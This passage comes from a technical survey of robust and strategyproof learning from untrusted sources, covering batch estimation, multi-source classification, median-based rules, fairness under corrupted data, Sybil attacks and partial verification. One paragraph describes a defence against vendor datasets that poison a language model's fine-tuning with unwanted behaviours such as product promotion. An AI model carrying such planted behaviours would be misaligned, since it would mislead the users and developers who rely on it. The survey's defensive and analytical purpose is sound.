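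At about the same time, Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, instead looked for a subset containing a share 1 − ε of the sources whose batches vary no more than honest batches would. They measured this variation by averaging the tth power of the deviations, where a larger t penalises extreme batches more heavily. Most of any such subset must be honest, and the rest cannot be extreme enough to move its average far. Searching all subsets would take too long, so they used the *sum-of-squares* method, which replaces the search with an easier optimisation problem. The solution may not correspond to a real subset, but it has every property of one that can be proved with simple polynomial inequalities.

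Their main result concerns distributions with a known shape. For example, a firm might want to know, for each of many prices, the probability that a customer would buy at that price but not at the next one up. If a curve made of a few polynomial pieces can approximate these probabilities, the number of sources needed grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of prices. For a distribution of unknown shape, the number of sources needed grows at least in proportion to the number of possible values.

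Kamath, Majid and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy*, give an algorithm that combines the sum-of-squares approach with Jain and Orlitsky's accuracy. It compares the observed variance with the variance that the average implies, but does so within a single optimisation problem. The table compares the four methods, where s is the number of possible values. It omits constants and the allowance η.

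| Method | Error | Number of sources needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Valiant | ε/√k | (s + k)/ε² | exponential in s |
| Jain and Orlitsky | ε√(log(1/ε)/k) | s/(ε² log(1/ε)) | polynomial |
| Chen, Li and Moitra | ε^(1−1/t) × √(t/k) | polynomial in s for fixed t | polynomial for fixed t |
| Kamath and colleagues | ε√(log(1/ε)/k) | s/(ε² log(1/ε)) | polynomial |

Kamath and colleagues also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can remove the logarithm from the error. They prove this for methods that use the data only through approximate averages, so another kind of efficient method might do better.

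Their main aim is privacy, meaning that replacing one person's entire batch should barely change the probability of any possible estimate. This also limits how much any one liar can affect the result. With 1,000 possible values, 100 records per person and a target error of 0.05, the learner needs about 4,000 people without privacy and about 7,000 with a common privacy setting (a privacy loss of 1), ignoring constants and logarithms.

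All four methods need most of the sources to be honest. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) covers linear regression when most batches may be unreliable. It focuses on small batches, which matter in practice because, for example, few people rate many films.

### Classification and the failure of merging

Source labels also help a learner predict yes-or-no answers. When an adversary can corrupt a fixed share of individual records, the corruption causes some error that no amount of data can remove. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that more records per source can remove this error if the adversary controls fewer than half of the sources and the honest sources all draw from the same distribution. The learner's total error then approaches that of the best model in the class.

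Like Konstantinov and Lampert's weighting scheme, their method uses discrepancy, the largest difference in any one model's average error between two datasets. But here the learner has no clean reference set, so it compares the sources with one another. It keeps every source that is close to at least half of the others and trains on those.

To see why this works, let s now be the largest difference, across all models, between a model's average error on one honest source and its true error.

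1. Any two honest sources have a discrepancy of at most 2s. Since honest sources are in the majority, a threshold of 2s keeps all of them.
2. A manipulated source that passes the test must be within 2s of at least one honest source. Every model's average error on it is therefore within 3s of the truth.
3. At most a share ε of the kept sources are manipulated, so they distort a model's average error over all the kept data by at most 3εs.
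4. The honest data taken together has a smaller random error, s*. Every model's measured error is thus within s* + 3εs of its true error, and the chosen model is at most twice this amount worse than the best one.

Suppose ten sources hold 10,000 records each, one of them is manipulated, and the random error is 1/√(number of records). Then s is 0.01 and s* is 0.0033, so the chosen model is at most 0.013 worse than the best. An honest source that trained only on its own data would have a bound of 0.02, so sharing gives it a better guarantee. With many sources, the shared bound is lower only if less than about a third of them are manipulated, though the method tolerates any fraction below half.

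The learner loses this protection if it merges the data before training. Suppose ten regional offices each report on 900 of their own stores, saying whether each store sold out of a coat. One store in 18 is in an airport, and every airport store sold out. The nine honest offices report on a total of about 450 airport stores, all sold out. The tenth office invents 450 airport stores that did not sell out, and reports honestly on 450 city stores. The merged data then has about 450 airport reports on each side, and no training method can tell which side is true. If the learner keeps the office labels, it can see that nine offices agree and one disagrees.

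Konstantinov and colleagues prove that an adversary can do this to any learner that merges the data, even one that then uses a robust training method. With probability above 1/20, the error exceeds ε/(8(1 − ε)), however many sources and records there are. The adversary in this proof controls only a fixed set of sources, so it is no stronger than the one their filter withstands, and the difference in results comes entirely from the source labels.

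Source labels help less when each source supplies few records. If airport stores were so rare that hardly any office had more than one, each manipulated office could invent a single airport store and its report would still look like an honest one. Konstantinov and colleagues use this idea to prove a lower bound of ε/(8k) on the error. Adding sources does not reduce this bound if the share of manipulated ones stays the same.

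In their guarantee, the damage from manipulated sources also grows with the complexity of the model, because each source needs enough records to estimate the error of every model in the class. *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) avoids this by applying its batch-cleaning method to classification. The method looks for disagreement between sources on one set of outcomes at a time, so no single source needs enough data to assess every model. With enough sources, the excess error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)/k), whatever the model's complexity. The method takes too long to run for most classes of model, but the paper gives an efficient version for models that use one numerical feature and predict yes within a limited number of intervals.

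A learner may not need a majority of honest sources if it can assume something about what the bad sources teach. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) considers a developer that adapts a language model using datasets from several vendors to teach it a useful behaviour. Some vendors' data may also teach unwanted behaviours, such as promoting a product. The method assumes that more vendors teach the useful behaviour than teach any single unwanted one. With ten vendors, this would hold if four taught the useful behaviour and two groups of three each taught a different unwanted one, but it would fail if five colluded on the same unwanted behaviour. The developer also has to know which vendor supplied each example.

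### Sources with different data

Comparing sources is harder when honest ones hold different kinds of data. *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) assumes that one true rule applies to everyone but that each source may see different cases, as when a speech recognition system learns from users with different accents. A model that is right for 99.9 percent of the data might still fail completely for a small group of users, so the aim is to give every honest source an accurate model.

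No single model can guarantee accurate predictions for every honest source, even with unlimited data and only one liar. Suppose eight managers run only city stores and two run only airport stores. One airport manager reports that airport stores always sell out, and the other reports that they never do. Nobody else has data on airport stores, so the learner cannot tell who is lying. Any single model's prediction for airport stores may therefore be wrong for the honest manager.

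The learner can solve the problem by giving the two managers different models, each consistent with that manager's own reports. The honest manager then has an accurate model, and the liar's model does not matter. Training every source's model separately would always work, but it would need as much data per source as if nobody shared anything. Qiao's algorithm uses much less:

1. Collect some records from each source that does not yet have a model.
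2. Find a group containing at least 90 percent of these sources whose records all fit one rule in the class. The honest sources form such a group if at most 10 percent of the sources are liars.
3. Test this rule on new records from each source, and give it to every source for which it is accurate. With high probability, this takes care of at least half of the remaining sources.
4. Repeat until liars might make up more than a tenth of the sources that are left, then train a separate model for each of those.

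If a fraction ε of n sources lie, the total data needed is of order εn + ln n times what one source would need alone, provided n is not much larger than the complexity of the rule being learned. For 1,000 sources with 1 percent lying, this is about 17 times as much data, ignoring constants, compared with 1,000 times as much for training on each source separately. The method requires honest sources to make no labelling errors.

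The εn overhead is unavoidable. Suppose only one honest source has informative data, and each of the εn dishonest sources imitates that kind of data but makes up a different rule. The learner cannot tell which of these εn + 1 sources is honest, so it has to collect enough data to learn a rule for each.

Step 2 of the algorithm may also take exponential time, because the learner has to search for a large group of sources that do not contradict one another. This is at least as hard as finding a large set of people in a social network who all know each other, which is known to be difficult. Qiao conjectures that no efficient algorithm can save much data when the number of liars grows steadily with the number of sources.

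### Honest users among a dishonest majority

In Qiao's model, honest sources can always rely on their own data. *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice* (Christiano, 2016) uses the same advantage to protect honest users even when most other users are dishonest. In each round, one user chooses among M experts, which could be forecasters, recommendation methods or anything else that offers advice. The user then sees how well every expert would have done and posts the results publicly, though dishonest users can post anything.

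Christiano measures an algorithm by the honest users' *regret*, which is their total loss minus the loss they would have had by all following the single best expert for them from the start. A user who learns alone has a regret of order √(r log M) after r decisions. If h honest users knew who else was honest, they could share everything, and each would have a regret of order √(r log M/h).

Christiano's algorithm gives each expert an overall weight, which rises when the expert's advice does better than the algorithm's combined choice and falls when it does worse. It also learns from each user's posts how much to include each expert in that user's rounds. An expert's weight doesn't change in rounds that leave it out. If dishonest users post false results to discredit a good expert, the algorithm soon stops including that expert in their rounds, so they can no longer reduce its weight.

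The proof has two steps. First, an expert cannot outperform the combined choice by much in the rounds that include it, because its weight would then exceed the total available. Second, the algorithm learns to include each expert in rounds where it does well, so the expert's total advantage in those rounds is nearly as large as if it had advised only the honest users. Therefore, no expert can do much better for the honest users than the algorithm does. Over T rounds with N users, the basic version limits the honest users' total regret to order √(T(log M + N)).

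An improved version also learns roughly what share of the users are honest. The table applies this version's bound to a case with a million experts and 1,000 users, where each user makes the same number of decisions. It shows regret per honest user as a fraction of the regret from learning alone, ignoring constants and smaller terms.

| Honest share of users | If honest users knew who was honest | With Christiano's algorithm |
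|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Even when nine users in ten are dishonest, sharing cuts each honest user's regret by about half. Most of the remaining regret arises because users have to learn from their own experience whose posts are useful to them. Some of this regret is unavoidable. If users fall into ten groups with unrelated tastes, a new user has to work out which group to follow, even if everyone already knows how the others are grouped.

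The best expert doesn't have to be the same for all honest users. If they fall into a few groups with different tastes, each user's extra loss is about what it would be if they were choosing among only as many experts as there are groups. The guarantee does not cover users who post false results, and the algorithm doesn't need to identify who is honest.

These results require more information than many real systems have. Users must learn how every expert would have performed, including those they did not follow, but someone who watches a recommended film learns nothing about the films they skipped. The algorithm also stores at least one weight for every pair of expert and user, so at least a billion weights in the example. The bound grows with the number of users, and one actor may be able to inflate that number by posing as many sources.

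The algorithm starts with no information about users except which posts are theirs. Christiano suggests that side information, such as who is friends with whom, could lead to much stronger bounds, because friends may be especially likely to have similar tastes and to be either all honest or all dishonest. He leaves open how to use it.

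## Small groups and groups taken over by liars

Public groups protect a fitted line or plane against self-interested coalitions, but they also make sabotage easier. If a rule needs a sensible answer from every group, an attacker only has to take over one, and the smallest group is the easiest target because it takes the fewest liars to control.

### Half of one group is enough

The six sources in the earlier example have the resistant line y = 1 + 0.18x. The left group has values of 1, 0 and 2 at x = 0, 1 and 2, and the right group has values of 1, 3 and 1.9 at x = 3, 4 and 5. If the sources at x = 4 and x = 5 both report 1,000, the only line with a median residual of zero in each group is y = 250x − 250. The prediction at x = 0 falls from 1 to −250, even though every source in the left group was honest.

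The same attack works against the generalised resistant hyperplane of Chen and colleagues. Suppose the rule uses the median in every group, and liars make up a majority of one group. If the liars all report at least a million, the plane must reach a million somewhere in that group, because otherwise most of the group's residuals would be positive.

An honest majority in every group prevents this. Each group then has an honest member on or above the plane and one on or below it, so somewhere in the group's territory the plane takes a value in the honest range. No flat boundary touches all d groups, so fixing the plane roughly at one place in each group limits how far it can move anywhere else. This limit may be loose, because if two groups almost touch, a small shift in each can tilt the line steeply. Leaving out the middle third, as Tukey's version does, reduces the tilt but makes the groups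 smaller.

The breakdown point is therefore half the smallest group's share of all the sources. With d equal groups that together include every source, this is 1/(2d), so a line through two halves breaks down at 1/4. A line through the outer thirds breaks down at 1/6, because each group has only a third of the sources. Using a rank other than the median lowers the breakdown point. If head office sets the largest residual in each group to zero, a single store can push the forecasts as high as it likes.

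For a single forecast, head office could take the median within each country and then the median of those medians. An attacker would need to control half of the stores in half of the countries, or about 1/4 of all stores. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (Labo, 2024) studies this kind of rule as a way to save memory when processing streaming data. With b groups of b records, the exact breakdown point is (⌈b/2⌉/b)², or 9 records in 25 for five groups of five. Each further stage of medians roughly halves the breakdown point.

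| Rule | What the attacker needs | Share of all sources | Out of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single overall median | half of everyone | 1/2 | 600 |
| Median of many group medians | half of the members in half of the groups | about 1/4 | about 300 |
| Line through two halves | half of one group | 1/4 | 300 |
| Line through the outer thirds | half of one group | 1/6 | 200 |
| Plane through d equal groups | half of one group | 1/(2d) | 600/d |

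The two rules that break down at about 1/4 do so for different reasons. In the median of medians, the other countries can outvote one that liars have captured. A plane with d coefficients has to fit all d groups, so every group affects it.

These shares assume that the liars are concentrated in the groups where they do the most damage. If they were spread evenly across the groups, each rule would tolerate lying by nearly half of the sources. For a single forecast, the learner could make an even spread more likely by assigning sources to groups at random. Groups used to fit a plane can't be assigned this way because they have to be far apart in feature space. Stores with similar public features may also have similar reasons to lie, which would put many of the liars in the same groups.

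Unequal group sizes make it easier for liars to take over a group. For 1,000 stores and three features, the worst-case guarantee for publicly separable groups was about 16 stores per group, so eight liars, or 0.8 percent of the chain, could be enough to take one over.

Rules without groups are not always safer. In the earlier example of one department store and eleven kiosks, the leverage-weighted rule's fit always passes through the department store's report, so the department store can move the fit anywhere by lying, even though it is only one source in twelve. But a breakdown point does not have to shrink as the number of dimensions grows. For the related problem of finding the centre of a cloud of points, *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* cites estimators based on Tukey depth whose breakdown point is 1/3 in high dimensions.

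### Sabotage and bribery

The attack on the six sources does not contradict group strategyproofness, which covers only sources that care about their own predictions. The two liars wanted predictions of 3 and 1.9, and they got 750 and 1,000. Such bad predictions would not deter someone whose aim is to leave the store at x = 0 without coats.

Group strategyproofness does not cover bribes either. The five stores want forecasts of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16, so the median is 10. If the third store reports 12, the median rises to 12. The forecast is then 2 too high for that store, but 2 closer to what each of the two stores with the highest demand wants. If every unit of error costs each store the same amount of money, those two stores can compensate the third and still save money.

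### When every group needs an accurate model

Small groups are also vulnerable when the learner ignores them while fitting a model but wants the model to work for everyone. Suppose 1 percent of all records are false and a group supplies 5 percent of the records. If all the false records belong to that group, a fifth of its data is false.

Under Kearns and Li's limit for yes-or-no predictions, an adversary who controls 1 percent of the records can force an error rate of about 1 percent. If all the errors fall on the same small group, here the airport stores, the model is wrong for about 20 percent of that group, even though head office sees 99 percent accuracy overall.

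Konstantinov and Lampert (2021, *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*) work out the consequences for two common measures of fairness between a minority and a majority. The *demographic parity* gap is the difference between the two groups' rates of positive predictions, such as loan approvals. The *equal opportunity* gap is the same difference counted only among people for whom a positive prediction would be correct, such as applicants who would repay.

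Their adversary, like Kearns and Li's, can replace each record with probability ε, and can also falsify group membership. They prove that, for some sets of classifiers, every learner faces situations in which it has at least a 50 percent chance of making the parity gap larger than necessary by

ε / (2p(1 − p)(1 − ε)),

where p is the minority's share of the population. If the formula gives more than 1, the extra gap is 100 percentage points. Collecting more data does not reduce it. With 1 percent of records false, the formula gives:

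| Minority's share of the population | Extra parity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 3.2 |
| 5% | 10.6 |
| 1% | 51 |
| 0.5% | 100 |

The proof adapts Kearns and Li's idea of two worlds that produce the same data. Suppose a lender has 10,000 records, of which 100 are false, and the minority is 5 percent of applicants. Applications come in four types, and the learner can't tell which of these worlds it is in:

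| Record | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Type A, majority, repaid | 9,355 honest | 9,355 honest |
| Type B, minority, defaulted | 445 honest | 445 honest |
| Type C, minority, repaid | 50 honest | 50 false |
| Type C, majority, defaulted | 50 false | 50 honest |
| Type D, majority, defaulted | 50 honest | 50 false |
| Type D, minority, repaid | 50 false | 50 honest |

The learner chooses between two classifiers. Both approve type A and reject type B, but one approves type C and rejects type D, while the other does the reverse. In world 1, the classifier that approves type C is always correct. It gives loans to 10.1 percent of the minority and 99.5 percent of the majority, a gap of 89.4 points. The classifier that approves type D misjudges about 1 percent of applicants and gives loans to none of the minority and all of the majority, a gap of 100 points. In world 2, the two classifiers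 swap roles.

This example shows only how much an adversary can add to the gap. It does not represent a realistic lender, because even the better classifier is very unequal. The result also depends on which classifiers the learner may use. A classifier that rejects everybody is useless but has no gap under any attack, so a learner that can choose it can always achieve perfect fairness.

For equal opportunity, the relevant group is smaller still, because it includes only the minority members who deserve a positive prediction. If they make up a share q of the population, the extra gap is ε/(2q(1 − ε)), provided ε is small compared with both q and the share of people who should get a negative prediction. If the minority is 5 percent of applicants and 40 percent of its members would repay, q is 2 percent, and falsifying 1 percent of the records can add 25 percentage points to the gap.

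The adversary can do similar harm without reducing accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert construct cases in which the learner picks a classifier as accurate as any available, but with a parity gap that is ε/(2p) larger than necessary, or 10 percentage points for the 5 percent minority. Testing the model's accuracy would not reveal the problem, and a firm that does not record group membership when it uses the model might not notice for a long time.

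Given enough data, two simple algorithms match these limits up to a constant factor. One minimises the error plus λ times the gap, both measured on the corrupted data, where λ is the weight given to fairness. The other applies when a single classifier has both the lowest error and the smallest gap. It picks any classifier whose error and gap are each close to the lowest measured on the corrupted data. To set the cutoffs for "close", the learner needs to know ε and p, which it could estimate by having a trusted authority check a small random sample.

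The constants are large, however. For a 5 percent minority and λ = 1, if 0.1 percent of records are false, the first algorithm's upper bound on the sum of error and gap is about 23 points above the minimum, while the proved lower limit is about 1 point. If 1 percent are false, the upper bound is more than 100 points above the minimum, which makes it useless.

The limits are less severe if the learner can randomise its decisions. In the lending example, approving types C and D by coin toss would halve the extra gap in whichever world is real. Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise* that randomised classifiers can satisfy demographic parity and lose accuracy only of order ε, where ε is the fraction of false records. That is the best possible order even without a fairness requirement. For equal opportunity, the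 unavoidable loss is of order √ε, which, ignoring constants, is 10 percent when 1 percent of the records are false.

Reliable information about group membership would also help, but only against some adversaries. If records are falsified at random and nobody can lie about membership, the share of false records in each group is about ε, and the extra gap is of order ε however small the minority is. But an adversary who chooses which sources to take over can pick them all from the minority. The share of false records in that group is then ε/p again, even if membership is verified.

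### What truthful rules can promise the worst-off group

When sources are strategic instead of adversarial, a designer can try to protect small groups by giving their reports more weight. Economists and computer scientists have studied this as the problem of placing a library on a street when each resident's group is publicly known but residents may lie about where they live. Choosing one location is mathematically the same as choosing one forecast, and a resident's distance from the library corresponds to a store's forecast error.

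Zhou, Li and Chan (2021), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Group-Fair Facility Location Problems*, show that no strategyproof rule without a lottery can have a finite approximation ratio when the goal is to equalise errors between groups. Suppose each of two groups contains one store. A forecast halfway between the amounts they want makes the difference in their errors zero, so a rule that ever chooses another forecast has an infinite ratio. If the stores want 0 and 20 coats, the rule must choose 10. If they want 0 and 10, it must choose 5, but then the second store can report 20 and get the 10 it wants.

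A more modest goal is to limit the error of whichever group is worst off. Zhou and colleagues prove that choosing the median of the largest group keeps the worst-off group's total or average error within three times the lowest possible value, and that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a factor below two without randomizing. The overall median also guarantees a factor of three for average error, but its factor for total error grows with the number of groups.

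They reject the median of group medians as an alternative because it can be inaccurate. It does keep sources honest if the groups and tie-break are fixed, since a store that lies can only push its own group's median further from what it wants. But suppose two groups have one store each that wants 0 coats, and a third has 98 stores that want 10. The rule returns 0, which gives the large group a total error of 980. A forecast of about 9.9 would keep every group's total error below 10.

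*Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (Guo and Zhou, 2026) gives a rule, BALANCED, that achieves the best possible ratio of 2. Head office assigns each group a weight. For each candidate forecast, it counts the group's members at or below the forecast and those above it, and multiplies both counts by the group's weight. The rule picks the lowest forecast at which the largest weighted count at or below is at least as large as the largest weighted count above. To limit average errors, each group's weight is one divided by its size, so the weighted counts are shares of the group.

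To prove this, suppose the rule's forecast is lower than the best one by D. In the worst case, no store wants anything strictly between the two. Moving from the best forecast down to the rule's raises a group's weighted error by at most D times its weighted number of members above the rule's forecast. At the best forecast, the worst-off group's error is already at least D times the largest weighted number of members any group has below that forecast. By the rule's definition, the number below is at least as large as the number above, so the error at most doubles. The same reasoning applies if the rule's forecast is too high.

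Suppose a chain has 95 city stores and five airport stores. Of the city stores, 50 want 10 coats each and 45 want 30 each. The airport stores want 40 each.

| Rule | Forecast | Average error, city stores | Average error, airport stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall median, or median of the city stores | 10 | 9.5 | 30 |
| BALANCED, weighted for average errors | 30 | 10.5 | 10 |

BALANCED cuts the airport stores' error by two thirds and increases the city stores' error slightly. But the weights that protect the airport stores also give them more influence over the forecast. If all five airport stores and one city store that wants 30 report 1,000, the forecast becomes 1,000, because any lower forecast would have all five airport reports above it and at most 94 of the 95 city reports at or below it. Six percent of the sources can therefore raise the forecast as high as they like, and the five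 airport stores alone can lower it. An attacker would need about half of the chain's stores to do the same to the overall median.

Guo and Zhou prove that BALANCED is strategyproof, and a self-interested airport store would not want a forecast of 1,000. The sabotage matters only if someone with another aim can control a whole small group, which is much easier with five stores than with fifty.

### A group that lies in unison

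Liars are also harder to detect when they take over a whole group. Jalan and Papachristou (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, study a social network in which each user has a private opinion but expresses a mixture of that opinion and what their neighbours express. Some users act as if they held a different private opinion, to pull their neighbours towards their real one.

A platform that knows the links between users, and how easily neighbours influence them, can work backwards from the opinions users express to the private opinions they acted on. The proposed method then predicts each user's opinion from features such as community membership, using a regression that repeatedly sets aside the records that fit worst. It flags the users whose opinions are furthest from the predictions. The platform has to know how many liars there are, and the features have to determine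 honest opinions exactly.

If community membership is the only feature, the regression estimates one opinion per community. The method's general guarantee requires every community to have more than 16 honest members for each liar in the whole network, even if all the liars belong to that community. The number of liars must therefore be below a seventeenth of the smallest community. (For two communities, Jalan and Papachristou give the limit as a seventeenth of the larger one, but this cannot be right in general, since a single liar might then be the only member of the smaller one.)

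Recovery can fail if the liars include everyone in the smallest community. Suppose a community of 40 people all act on the same false opinion. The regression fits them perfectly, so none of them looks suspicious. If only 30 of the 40 lie, the regression will probably fit the majority, and the ten honest members will look like the liars.

In tests on networks from Twitter, Reddit and political blogs, the method identified simulated liars with high accuracy when they made up between 5 and 20 percent of users. But the researchers chose the liars at random, which leaves most large communities with an honest majority. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well the method handles attacks that target one community.

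No algorithm could solve this problem using group membership alone, because public information shows which sources belong together but not which are honest. Suppose every airport store reports a demand of 30 coats and every city store reports 10. The airport stores may need 30, or they may need 10 and have agreed to say 30. The reports and the public features are the same in both cases, so any deterministic rule gives the airport stores the same forecast. Its errors in the two cases add up to at least 20 coats, so it is wrong by at least 10 in one of them.

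The learner must risk either fitting a group's lies or ignoring a group that is truly different. A plane through public groups follows the majority of each group, so it fits a truly different group but also fits the false data of a group that lies. A filter that removes unusual records excludes the false data but also excludes the truly different group.

The learner needs evidence about the values themselves, such as an audit, to tell the two cases apart. It should audit each group separately. If half of a group's members are lying, checking five of them at random finds at least one liar about 97 percent of the time, whatever the group's size. If the learner instead checks 20 stores at random from a large chain in which 5 percent are in airports, it has a 36 percent chance of checking no airport stores.

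## When accounts or group membership can be faked

Every guarantee so far depends on a count of sources, and many also depend on knowing which public group each source belongs to. Online, both the count and the group memberships may be wrong, because one person can run many accounts and people can sometimes pass as members of a group they do not belong to.

### One actor with many accounts

In a *Sybil attack*, one actor opens many accounts and the learner counts each as a separate source. The actor may not need to misreport any value. The managers of the five stores want forecasts of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16, so the median is 10. If the fifth manager opens four extra accounts and reports 16 from all five, the learner has nine reports with a median of 16.

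A rule is *false-name-proof* if no source can gain by using extra accounts, whatever it reports from them. The median is not false-name-proof, but the *target rule*, a special kind of generalised median, is. Head office picks a target before it sees any reports. It uses the target as the forecast if the target lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise uses the report nearest to the target. Extra accounts can only widen the range of reports. If the forecast is the target, widening the range changes nothing. If the forecast is the lowest report, a wider range can only lower it, which no source wants.

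The target rule ignores how many sources hold each view. If 999 stores want 10 coats, one wants 30 and the target is 30, the forecast is 30. With n sources, the squared error can therefore be n times the minimum, compared with at most twice the minimum for the median. This problem is hard to avoid if the rule must be efficient, meaning that it never picks an outcome when another would suit some source better and none worse. Todo, Okada and Yokoo (2019) show in *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* that for any efficient false-name-proof rule, there is another that every source likes equally well and that ignores the number of accounts behind each view. They also prove that no deterministic rule is both efficient and false-name-proof when the learner has to choose two numbers at once, each from a list of at least three, and sources care about the sum of the two errors.

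To count people, a learner therefore has to verify something about them. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* that, without a central authority, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as that all participants have equal resources. An authority helps only if it gives each person exactly one identity, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur offers no way to ensure this.

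### Confining false accounts to one group

Verified groups can partly serve the same purpose. Suppose 90 honest sources belong to nine groups of ten, and one actor opens 100 accounts in a tenth group that has no honest members. The false accounts outnumber the honest sources, so the actor can set the overall median to any value.

Now suppose the learner uses the median of group medians, taking the lower of any two middle values. If the nine honest groups have medians of 6, 7, 8 and so on up to 14, the actor can get a forecast of 10 by reporting a million from the tenth group, or 9 by reporting zero. Opening more accounts in that group would not move the forecast any further.

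This protection depends on keeping the actor out of the other groups. An actor who could join any group would need only 56 accounts to push the forecast as high as they liked: one in the tenth group and 11 in each of five others. The overall median would withstand up to 90 accounts. Unverified groups can therefore be worse than no groups, because a two-stage median breaks down at a lower share of false reports than an overall median does.

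The verifier must therefore stop people from inventing groups or joining groups they don't belong to. It does not have to check that each person has only one account, as long as actors with extra accounts dominate fewer than half of the groups. A fitted plane needs stronger protection, because liars who dominate even one group can move the plane as far as they like.

*Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) describes a stricter system for a fixed eligible population. A registrar gives each verified person one credential, and the collector uses serial numbers to reject repeated use. But authentication "proves identity rather than motive", so a real member can still take part in bad faith. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026), which tests a design for online deliberation, requires this kind of verification to be in place already. Its simulated attackers are coalitions of genuine members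 making up as much as 25 percent of participants.

### The cost of capping a group's weight

The median of group medians gives every group one vote, whatever its size. A less drastic method caps each group's total weight. Each source gets a weight of 1 unless its group exceeds the cap, in which case the members share the cap equally. The learner then takes the weighted median of all the reports. In the example, the nine groups of ten have a total weight of 90. The table shows how far the actor in the tenth group could push the forecast, and how the same cap would affect 100 real people in that group.

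| Cap on a group's weight | Highest forecast the actor can force | Weight of each member if all 100 are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | 1 |
| 80 | 94th percentile of honest reports | 0.8 |
| 45 | 75th percentile | 0.45 |
| 10 | 56th percentile | 0.1 |

The learner has to choose the cap without knowing whether the tenth group is one person or a hundred. If it is a hundred real people who want 30 coats each, and the other 90 sources want 10 each, a cap of 10 produces a forecast of 10. Most people, however, want 30.

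Limiting each account's weight instead of each group's does not solve the problem. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a knowledge base in which new accounts start with a small weight and have to earn more. An actor with m new accounts still has m times the starting weight, which outweighs established members if m is large enough. The delay before accounts gain influence is only a weak barrier to a patient attacker.

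### When some groups can pass as others

Verification often rules out some false claims but not others. Green and Laffont (1986) studied this problem, known as *partial verification*, in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*. Each source's true type determines which other types it can pass as. A perfectly verified partition into groups is the special case in which no source can pass as a member of another group.

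Suppose head office can offer early delivery, which every store wants, to small, medium and large stores in any combination. If it can perfectly verify every store's size, all eight combinations are possible, including no stores at all. The table shows what happens when some stores can pass as others. The last column covers rules under which no store gains by making a false claim.

| Who can pass as whom | Who can receive early delivery | The same, if honesty must be the best choice |
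|---|---|---|
| Nobody as anybody else | any combination | any combination |
| Small as medium, medium as large | nobody; small; small and medium; medium and large; everybody | nobody; small; small and medium; everybody |
| Small as medium or large, medium as large | nobody; small; small and medium; everybody | the same |
| Small as medium, medium as large, large as small | nobody; any two sizes; everybody | nobody; everybody |

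In the second row, head office can serve medium and large stores while excluding small ones only if medium stores lie about their size. It has to reject every store that claims to be medium and accept every store that claims to be large. Medium stores then claim to be large, which small stores cannot do. If the rule relied on truthful reports, it would have to accept stores that claim to be medium, and small stores could get in by making the same claim. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) use this example in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* to show why designers cannot always restrict themselves to rules that rely on truthful reports.

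The circular case in the last row comes from Green and Laffont, through Ball and Kattwinkel's *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (2025). Stores of any two sizes can receive early delivery, but each pair of sizes requires a different test. To serve small and medium stores, head office must ask for proof that a store is medium, and to serve medium and large stores, it must ask for proof that a store is large.

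Ball and Kattwinkel's model covers checks that sometimes fail, such as a website's test of whether a customer is a student. An unreliable check can still deter lies. Suppose a small store gets 4 coats if it reports its size honestly. If it claims to be large, it gets 10 coats if the lie succeeds and none if head office detects it. If 30 percent of such lies succeed, a lying store gets 3 coats on average, so a store that wants the most coats on average does better by telling the truth.

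Verifiers can also save effort by ignoring lies that would not benefit the liar. In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019) start with rules under which suitable payments would lead people to report truthfully, then work out which false reports a verifier must block if there are no payments. In an example they cite, a government auctions business licences and checks that the winners have enough goods in stock. The check prevents companies from overstating what they can sell, but not from understating it.

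### Finding and learning the best rule

Imitation is *transitive* if, whenever type A can pass as type B and B can pass as C, A can also pass as C. This holds in the third row of the table but not in the second or fourth. Transitivity simplifies the designer's problem because any rule then has an equivalent under which sources report honestly. The designer works out which types the original rule would accept once everyone has used their best disguise, and accepts those types when they report honestly. Nobody gains a new reason to lie, because any type that could pass as a newly accepted one was already accepted. For example, if small stores can pass as medium ones, and medium ones were accepted because they could pass as large, then small stores could also pass as large and were accepted too.

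Zhang and colleagues prove that, without transitivity, finding the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it. This holds even if the only outcomes are acceptance and rejection and everybody wants to be accepted. With transitivity and shared preferences, they give an efficient algorithm. It builds a network with a chain of links for each type, one link per outcome. Cutting a link assigns its outcome to that type, and the link's weight is the designer's loss from that assignment. Extra links that cannot be cut rule out any assignment in which a type would gain by passing as another. The set of cuts with the smallest total weight that splits the network in two gives the best rule under which no type gains this way. A variant finds the best such randomized rule about as quickly.

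The algorithm for rules without lotteries requires types to share the same preferences. If types have different single-peaked preferences, like stores that want different forecasts, finding the best honest rule without lotteries is NP-hard, even with only three outcomes and transitive imitation.

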